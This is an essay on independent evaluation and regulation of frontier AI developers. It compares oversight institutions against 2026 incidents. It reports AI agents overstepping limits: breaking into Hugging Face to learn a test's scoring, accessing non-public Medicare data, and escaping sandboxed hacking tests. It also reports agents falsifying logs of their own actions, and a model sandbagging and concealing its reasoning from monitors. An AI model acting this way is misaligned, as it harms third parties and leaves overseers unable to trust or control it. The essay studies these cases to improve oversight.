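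*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, compared the later careers of 336 lawyers at the SEC, the American stock-market regulator, with their results in 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. A lawyer who wanted a job at a private law firm might go easy on the firm's likely clients, or might fight hard to demonstrate skill. Across the whole sample, lawyers who later joined private firms tended to have been more aggressive, which supports the second explanation. Lawyers based in Washington, however, showed some signs of leniency.

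Developers want to hire people who can break their models' protections, just as law firms that defend companies want people who know how to build a case against them. A tester who hopes for a job with a developer therefore has a reason to find jailbreaks. But the tester could impress the developer by reporting a jailbreak privately, and telling the public that a profitable model should stay off the market would probably do less for the tester's prospects. Limits on later jobs with developers therefore matter most for the people who write an overseer's conclusions or decide whether a model is released.

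Shares create a more direct conflict of interest than job prospects, especially when a company is about to list on the stock market. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible listings. If a former employee has $2 million in shares and an alarming report cuts the price by a tenth, the employee loses $200,000. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), people who leave AI companies usually cannot cash in their shares for some time. They may therefore start work as testers while much of their wealth still depends on their old employer.

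### What outsiders have found elsewhere

Outsiders have found serious faults in other kinds of AI without special access. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time, but one was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.7 per cent of the time. All three programs had improved when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested them.

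Outsiders can easily lose their access. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its site. Facebook said the researchers had broken its privacy rules, and they said the company wanted to stop their work.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their design varies widely. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold the makers of AI systems to account, and that much depends on the rules outside auditors work under. The Gujarat experiment supports the second point, since the same audit firms reported more honestly under better rules.

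For their study, Buolamwini and Gebru needed only a set of photographs and the service that ordinary customers used. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used a similar method to discover what its unreleased agents were doing in July 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from the closer access it recommends, but its argument is sound.

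### What only insiders know

Many of the most useful warnings have come from people with ties to the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter of warning. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams, Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Two OpenAI employees also warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

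An overseer that refused to hire anyone from a developer would lose this kind of knowledge and struggle to fill its posts. Only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a British safety specialist with experience of nuclear power, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means "their careers have crossed" with those of people at the companies.

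But insiders can lose their jobs. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

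The public cannot tell which side is right about the dismissals. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. If that is true, an overseer's right to interview staff would achieve little without legal protection for those who answer. Insiders know where to look for problems, but they are badly placed to make the final judgment on a company that can dismiss them.

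### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months, but another organisation employs them. The arrangement is meant to let them see what insiders see while keeping the freedom of outsiders. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

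Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Faculty's evaluators may be excellent and honest, but their parent company earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's products. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a developer should evaluate it.

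OpenAI chose four smaller organisations. The table shows what each agreed to do. It draws on the announcements from Apollo Research (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026) and Transluce (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*), and on the terms Mowshowitz quotes for the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
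|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people for four months) | Whether models secretly work against their developer in training, tests or internal use | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward; later, OpenAI's monitoring | Sets its own priorities, but only within the access OpenAI agrees |
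| Transluce (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce may tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

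The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most worrying of these terms. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it could not publish those results. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report. That is better than giving it only to the managers whose work Transluce is examining, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own oversight.

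Evaluators also have less freedom to talk to staff than Altman's promise suggested. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

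Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's criticism. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners when no law required it to, but he thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. He says Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

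Developers and evaluators have argued most about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October. Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October. The company told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not ask to approve whole reports.

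Some delay before publication is reasonable, since a developer may need to fix a flaw before criminals read about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to do this. The contract should set a maximum delay, or a developer could postpone an embarrassing report until its new model was on sale.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how the need for future access can affect even a critical report. OpenAI first offered METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, two days on its premises. They eventually got six, but received a more complete set of records only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. But they admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted,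 edited and redacted the report.

It is too early to judge the pilots by their results. Transluce's team was due to start work in early December, so it cannot finish before mid-January 2027.

### Private testers with ties to developers

Developers can also limit what outside testers find by giving them little time. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five working days. SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. According to NPR, AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing organisations follow, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power".

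AEF-1's checklist covers evaluation staff who work for the developer at the time of the test, but not those who recently left it or hope to join it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during a METR assessment of the company, yet the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own published disclosures. Such disclosure lets readers discount a report, but it doesn't reduce the evaluator's interest in the job.

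Investments can tie a tester to several developers at once. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now examining the models of Anthropic's main rival. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake, if Anthropic still has it, but would not bar the work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

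A tester's competence matters as much as its ties. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed hacking tests and into other organisations' real systems. The cases involved misconfigured tests at Irregular, a private security company that tests models for developers. AISI takes no money from developers and made similar errors in July, so commercial ties need not have caused the mistake. Such ties matter more in the investigation afterwards. A tester that depends on developers for its income has a reason to blame the configuration rather than the model, and the developer has a reason to blame the tester. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, which is better than leaving the matter to Anthropic and Irregular.

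### What the remedies would cost

An overseer could require recruits to sell their shares in AI companies. This would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, and employees often have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell. A researcher who expects $2 million of shares to double would also give up $2 million in expected gains, and probably a higher salary. The United States already lets federal officials postpone capital gains tax when ethics rules force them to sell, and Congress could extend this to licensed private auditors. People who cannot sell yet could work on other companies' models, although how well a rival does may still affect the value of their shares.

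An overseer could impose a waiting period before hiring people who have worked for AI developers. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months, according to Bak-Coleman. In December 2026, a 48-month waiting period would reach back almost to the launch of ChatGPT and exclude nearly all the people who have trained recent frontier models. The overseer would do better to hire them, make them disclose those jobs, and keep them off assessments of their former employers for a year or two.

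A ban on joining a developer soon after assessing it would be easier to justify, because it applies when the temptation is strongest. OpenAI has included cool-off periods in its rules for embedded assessments. An overseer could make the ban easier to accept by continuing to pay departing staff for a year. If it had 100 testers and 20 left each year, this would add about a fifth to its salary bill. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would put off far more recruits, especially young ones.

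Random assignment, which Gujarat adopted for its auditors, would be harder with AI testers because they specialise. Apollo concentrates on deception and Goodfire on models' internal workings, so a lottery between them could easily assign a test to the wrong one. A regulator could instead draw lots among organisations with the same speciality, once there are enough of them. Testers would lose some freedom to choose their work, so a few might prefer to work for a developer.

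Mixed panels would make better use of the experts available now. Two American heart associations let experts with ties to a relevant company or its competitor discuss their medical guidelines, but not vote on the recommendations affected. An AI overseer could likewise let former employees of AI developers design the tests and explain the results, and have people without such ties vote on the conclusions. The voters could include biologists, security engineers and specialists in aviation or nuclear safety.

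Some experts would turn down a job without a vote. The voting members might also defer to the former insiders, whose knowledge and status would be hard to challenge. Kwak described this danger in finance. Publishing the votes and any dissenting opinions would at least give the voting members a reason to form their own views.

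## How would each institution have handled the cases of 2026, and can they be combined?

However an overseer chooses its staff, they can judge only what they get to see. Four cases from 2026 show how much they would have seen. In June an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian Medicare website, and the Australian government heard about it in September. In July other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Also in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a capable model whose weights anyone can now download. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical for hacking on the company's own scale.

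The comparison uses AISI as it is, with voluntary access and no power to stop anything. The other two institutions do not exist for AI, so their handling of the cases is estimated. The FDA-style regulator would approve models before sale, and the IAEA-style agency would count chips and check large training runs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had two warnings before the attack. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity again on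 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face a day later, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

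AISI would not have known about the model behind most of the attack. It was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the company had no reason to submit it. For the same reason, an FDA-style regulator would have received no application. Inspectors from an IAEA-style agency could have visited the data centre and seen only declared chips doing permitted work.

An overseer that received OpenAI's alerts and could pause its tests would have had 14 days to act between the June alert and the break-in, or six days if it had waited for the July alert. It might still have let the test continue, as OpenAI's staff did after seeing the evidence. The leaders responsible for responding did not realise that the agents were communicating, and an overseer that knew only what those leaders knew would not have realised it either.

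Others in the company knew more, since in May one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Someone on site who saw the raw alerts and had no stake in whether the test finished on time would therefore have been the most likely to stop the attack.

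Even the outside investigation depended on OpenAI. The company set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, and its own response to the attack was out of scope. METR judged that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had also falsified part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale. An investigator would therefore need logs that neither the company nor its agents could alter.

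METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* goes further and asks for the access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gets when it investigates American air crashes, where it does not have to negotiate with the airline over which days it may examine.

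### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Of the 2026 cases, Astra best suits an FDA-style regulator, because OpenAI had a finished product, a planned release and evidence to offer. In August OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing the model. AISI tested it before release but had no say in whether OpenAI released it.

The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of hacking requests designed to get round its protections, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its usual protections went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of trials, and Astra never did. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors did not detect that Astra was underperforming in tests when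 told to, and they sometimes missed certain kinds of sabotage that OpenAI had told it to carry out (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

OpenAI weighed these results itself and released Astra on 3 September, limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A regulator might well have approved the release on the same condition, but OpenAI would then have needed the regulator's permission to drop that condition.

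A regulator would also have wanted tests besides OpenAI's own. AISI did not publish its finding about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks until 28 September, 25 days after the release. A regulator that had seen only the perfect score in OpenAI's simulation would have been too confident.

A review need not have delayed the release much. If a 30-day review of the kind Demis Hassabis proposes had begun on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical ability, it would have ended on 6 September, three days after the actual release. A ten-month review would have lasted until June 2027. The 30-day review would have worked only if OpenAI had been ready to hand over a nearly finished model in early August and testers had reached their most worrying results within the month.

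An IAEA-style agency would have known that OpenAI had carried out a large training run. It could have objected if the run broke a treaty limit, but it would not have known how well the model could hack.

### The Medicare website

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then got into a Medicare statistics website and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

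The news took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach while searching old test and training records. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the warning took nine days in all to pass through the government.

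OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government sites, and the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

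None of the three institutions would have told Australia sooner. The AI Security Institute had signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May, but the agreement covers testing methods and research findings. An FDA-style regulator in Australia could have refused to let OpenAI sell the agent there, but OpenAI was not trying to sell it there. An IAEA-style agency would have been counting chips in another country.

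A deadline for reporting incidents would have helped, but a duty to monitor agents while they work would have helped more. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of documenting the breach, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days before the email. No reporting deadline could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Monitoring would also be cheaper than searching old records, on which OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day.

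The Australian committee has proposed deadlines for incident reports and independent audits with access to companies' systems, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. It also wants Australia's signals intelligence agency to get early access to new models, but only from companies that train frontier models in Australia. If a test were run elsewhere, Australia would have to rely on its power over OpenAI's Australian business. Australia may not even be able to punish the June breach. A government taskforce is checking whether OpenAI broke Australian law, but government sources thought a violation unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

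The IAEA also relays warnings about nuclear accidents, and that role fits this case better than inspection. The outside world learned of the April 1986 Chernobyl accident two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within months, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to warn, directly or through the IAEA, any other country that a nuclear accident may affect. An AI version would not require inspectors or a limit on training. The channel that the United States and China announced in September does something similar, but only for those two countries, so it does not cover Australia.

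### A Chinese model that anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model between those dates and published their results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its protections did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

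The testers were quick, but neither government could have used their results to delay publication. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Testers had even less warning of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Its developer published the weights on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later.

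Once a model's weights are public, repeated attempts at an attack may be cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length run in one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek's model was less capable in these simulations.

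It is not obvious that a regulator should have blocked Kimi K3, which was well behind the best models, and a British or American ban would not have stopped private individuals from downloading it. Since 2023, China has required companies to register chatbots with its internet regulator before offering them to the public. This approval step focuses mainly on content rather than on dangers like hacking.

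Of the three institutions, only an IAEA-style agency could have had authority over Moonshot, and only if China had joined. The agency would have needed rules on publishing weights as well as on training. Moonshot chose to leave up to 11 days between launch and publication of the weights. A treaty could make such a gap compulsory, lengthen it to a month or two, and give testers from several countries access in the meantime.

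### Where each design fails

Only the AISI rows in the table describe existing powers.

| Case | Institution | Would it have known? | Could it have acted? | How fast? | On whose word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | AISI (existing) | No | No | Too late to matter | OpenAI's, partly checked by METR |
| Hugging Face | FDA-style (hypothetical) | No, since OpenAI was selling nothing | No, unless it also controlled internal tests | With that control, up to 14 days before the break-in | OpenAI's alerts |
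| Hugging Face | IAEA-style (hypothetical) | No, since the work looked lawful | No | Too late to matter | Its inspectors', but only about chips |
| Astra | AISI (existing) | Yes | It could only advise | It tested before release but published one warning 25 days after | Its own |
| Astra | FDA-style (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes, by refusing or setting conditions | 30 days to 10 months | OpenAI's, with the regulator's checks |
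| Astra | IAEA-style (hypothetical) | It would have known about the training run but not the hacking ability | Only if the run broke a treaty limit | Before or during training | Its inspectors' |
| Medicare | AISI (existing) | No | No | Too late to matter | OpenAI's |
| Medicare | FDA-style (hypothetical) | No, since OpenAI was not selling the agent | No, unless it also controlled internal tests | With a reporting deadline, days after discovery | OpenAI's |
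| Medicare | IAEA-style (hypothetical) | Only if it also collected incident reports | It could have warned Australia | Days after discovery | OpenAI's, through the US government |
| Kimi K3 | AISI (existing) | Yes, once the service was public | It could only warn people | 7 days after launch | Its own and CAISI's |
| Kimi K3 | FDA-style (hypothetical) | Yes, if Moonshot applied or the model became public | It could have banned lawful use but not private copies | Before lawful sale | Moonshot's or its own |
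| Kimi K3 | IAEA-style (hypothetical) | Only about a large training run, if China had joined | Only if the run broke a treaty limit | Before publication | Its inspectors' |

Approval at the point of sale would have dealt properly only with Astra, because the two break-ins happened before OpenAI had anything to sell. Voluntary testing missed the models that OpenAI never submitted. National bodies had little power over Moonshot, and Australia's had none over a test run by an American company. An IAEA-style agency could have worked across borders, but it would have monitored the number of chips, which wasn't the issue in any of the cases.

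An FDA-style regulator could be adapted to license the places where companies test dangerous models, much as governments license laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It could not approve every experiment, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test alone, but it could require proper isolation, live monitoring and an outsider who sees the alerts. OpenAI has already moved some of its own checks earlier, and a licence would make such measures mandatory. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely, and monitors can now summon people who can stop a task.

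AISI would need a legal right to examine internal models. It has some relevant experience from trying to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and it published early lessons from that work in July. An international agency could start with incident warnings and a waiting period for open weights, and leave chip inspections until the technology was ready. These changes would make the three institutions more alike, which raises the question of whether they should share the work.

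### A testing institute with a regulator behind it

AISI's findings on Astra and Kimi K3 went to nobody with the power to act on them. The Commons committee's plan, in which AISI supplies evidence and a separate regulator enforces the limits, would fix this if the regulator had to respond.

American aviation has such a rule. The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines or manufacturers. It sends recommendations to the Department of Transportation, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the department must reply in writing within 90 days. The department can reject a recommendation but must give its reasons. Investigators can therefore criticise the regulator as well as the companies.

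Ninety days would be too long for a frontier model. An AI regulator could be required to answer within a week when testers find a serious danger before release, and within a day when AI agents are already attacking someone. The duty to reply matters more than the exact deadline, because without that duty the regulator could ignore an inconvenient finding as easily as a company can.

This arrangement would have handled Astra well. It would have prevented the Hugging Face attack only if the testers had also had access to internal tests, and it would have done little about Kimi K3.

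### Regulators that accept one another's tests

If every country tested every model, developers would have to go through one regulator after another, and the regulators would compete for the same few specialists. Suppose five regulators each needed 30 days. Testing in turn would take 150 days. If one regulator ran the full tests and the other four then spent ten days together on their own concerns, the process would take 40 days.

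Aviation regulators have worked in a similar way for decades. The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges a country to recognise another's certificate that an aircraft is fit to fly, as long as the certifying country's rules meet the international minimum. For new designs, the United States and the European Union have had a closer agreement since 2011. The manufacturer's home regulator does the full examination, while the other concentrates on unusual features and points where its own rules differ. It accepts most of the rest, so Boeing and Airbus do not go through two complete examinations.

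The British and American institutes have made a start by jointly testing versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, as well as Kimi K3 in 2026. But both sides see the model in a joint test, whereas accepting another country's result means trusting a test they did not run. That requires common methods and an agreed pass mark, which AI does not have. The home government must also let other countries see the model, and the White House's request in September showed that it may refuse.

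The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on other people's checks. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. During development, Boeing changed its MCAS flight-control software so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A faulty reading from one sensor could trigger this movement. In 2019 a review by American experts and nine foreign regulators found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents it sent the FAA. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work.

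Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, so their own approvals repeated its mistake. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU a day later and the United States a day after that. European officials then did much more of their own checking before letting the aircraft fly again, about two months after the FAA did.

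The same chain could easily form in AI oversight. A developer might test its own model, an auditor it pays might accept the results, an American regulator might accept the auditor's report, and Britain might accept the regulator's decision. Four organisations would then have approved a model that only the developer had tested. If three regulators each missed one dangerous model in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, fewer than one dangerous model in a hundred would get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If two of them copied the third, one in five would.

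Regulators could keep most of the savings and still catch many such mistakes. Four foreign regulators could each repeat a different quarter of the tests, without saying in advance which, and so cover the whole set between them. They should test the version that customers will get, because MCAS changed during development and AI models change much more easily. Each regulator should also keep the right to act alone in suspending a model, as China did with the 737 MAX.

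### An inspector of regulators

Mutual acceptance works only if each regulator is competent, so somebody has to check them. An international body could certify national regulators, as Trager and colleagues propose. Aviation shows that a single country can also penalize another country's weak regulator. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation authority for not meeting international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until the FAA restored the authority's rating in September 2023. The airlines lost business even though the FAA was not judging them, which gave them a reason to press their government for better oversight.

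A body of this kind would not need to see any model's weights. After the Hugging Face attack, it could have asked whether OpenAI's alert of 5 July had reached an official, whether that official understood it, and what they did next. After the Medicare breach, it could have asked why the American authorities had not warned Australia. No American regulator is currently responsible for handling such alerts or warning other countries, so the United States would have to create one before anybody could inspect it.

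Kimi K3 would remain the hardest case. An inspector of regulators could help only if China reviewed models for hacking ability before developers published their weights, and let foreigners check the quality of those reviews. Until then, other countries can do little more than test such models within days and tell people what they can do, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by a few months, but this delay will help only if the people who repair software learn what testers have found in the closed models.
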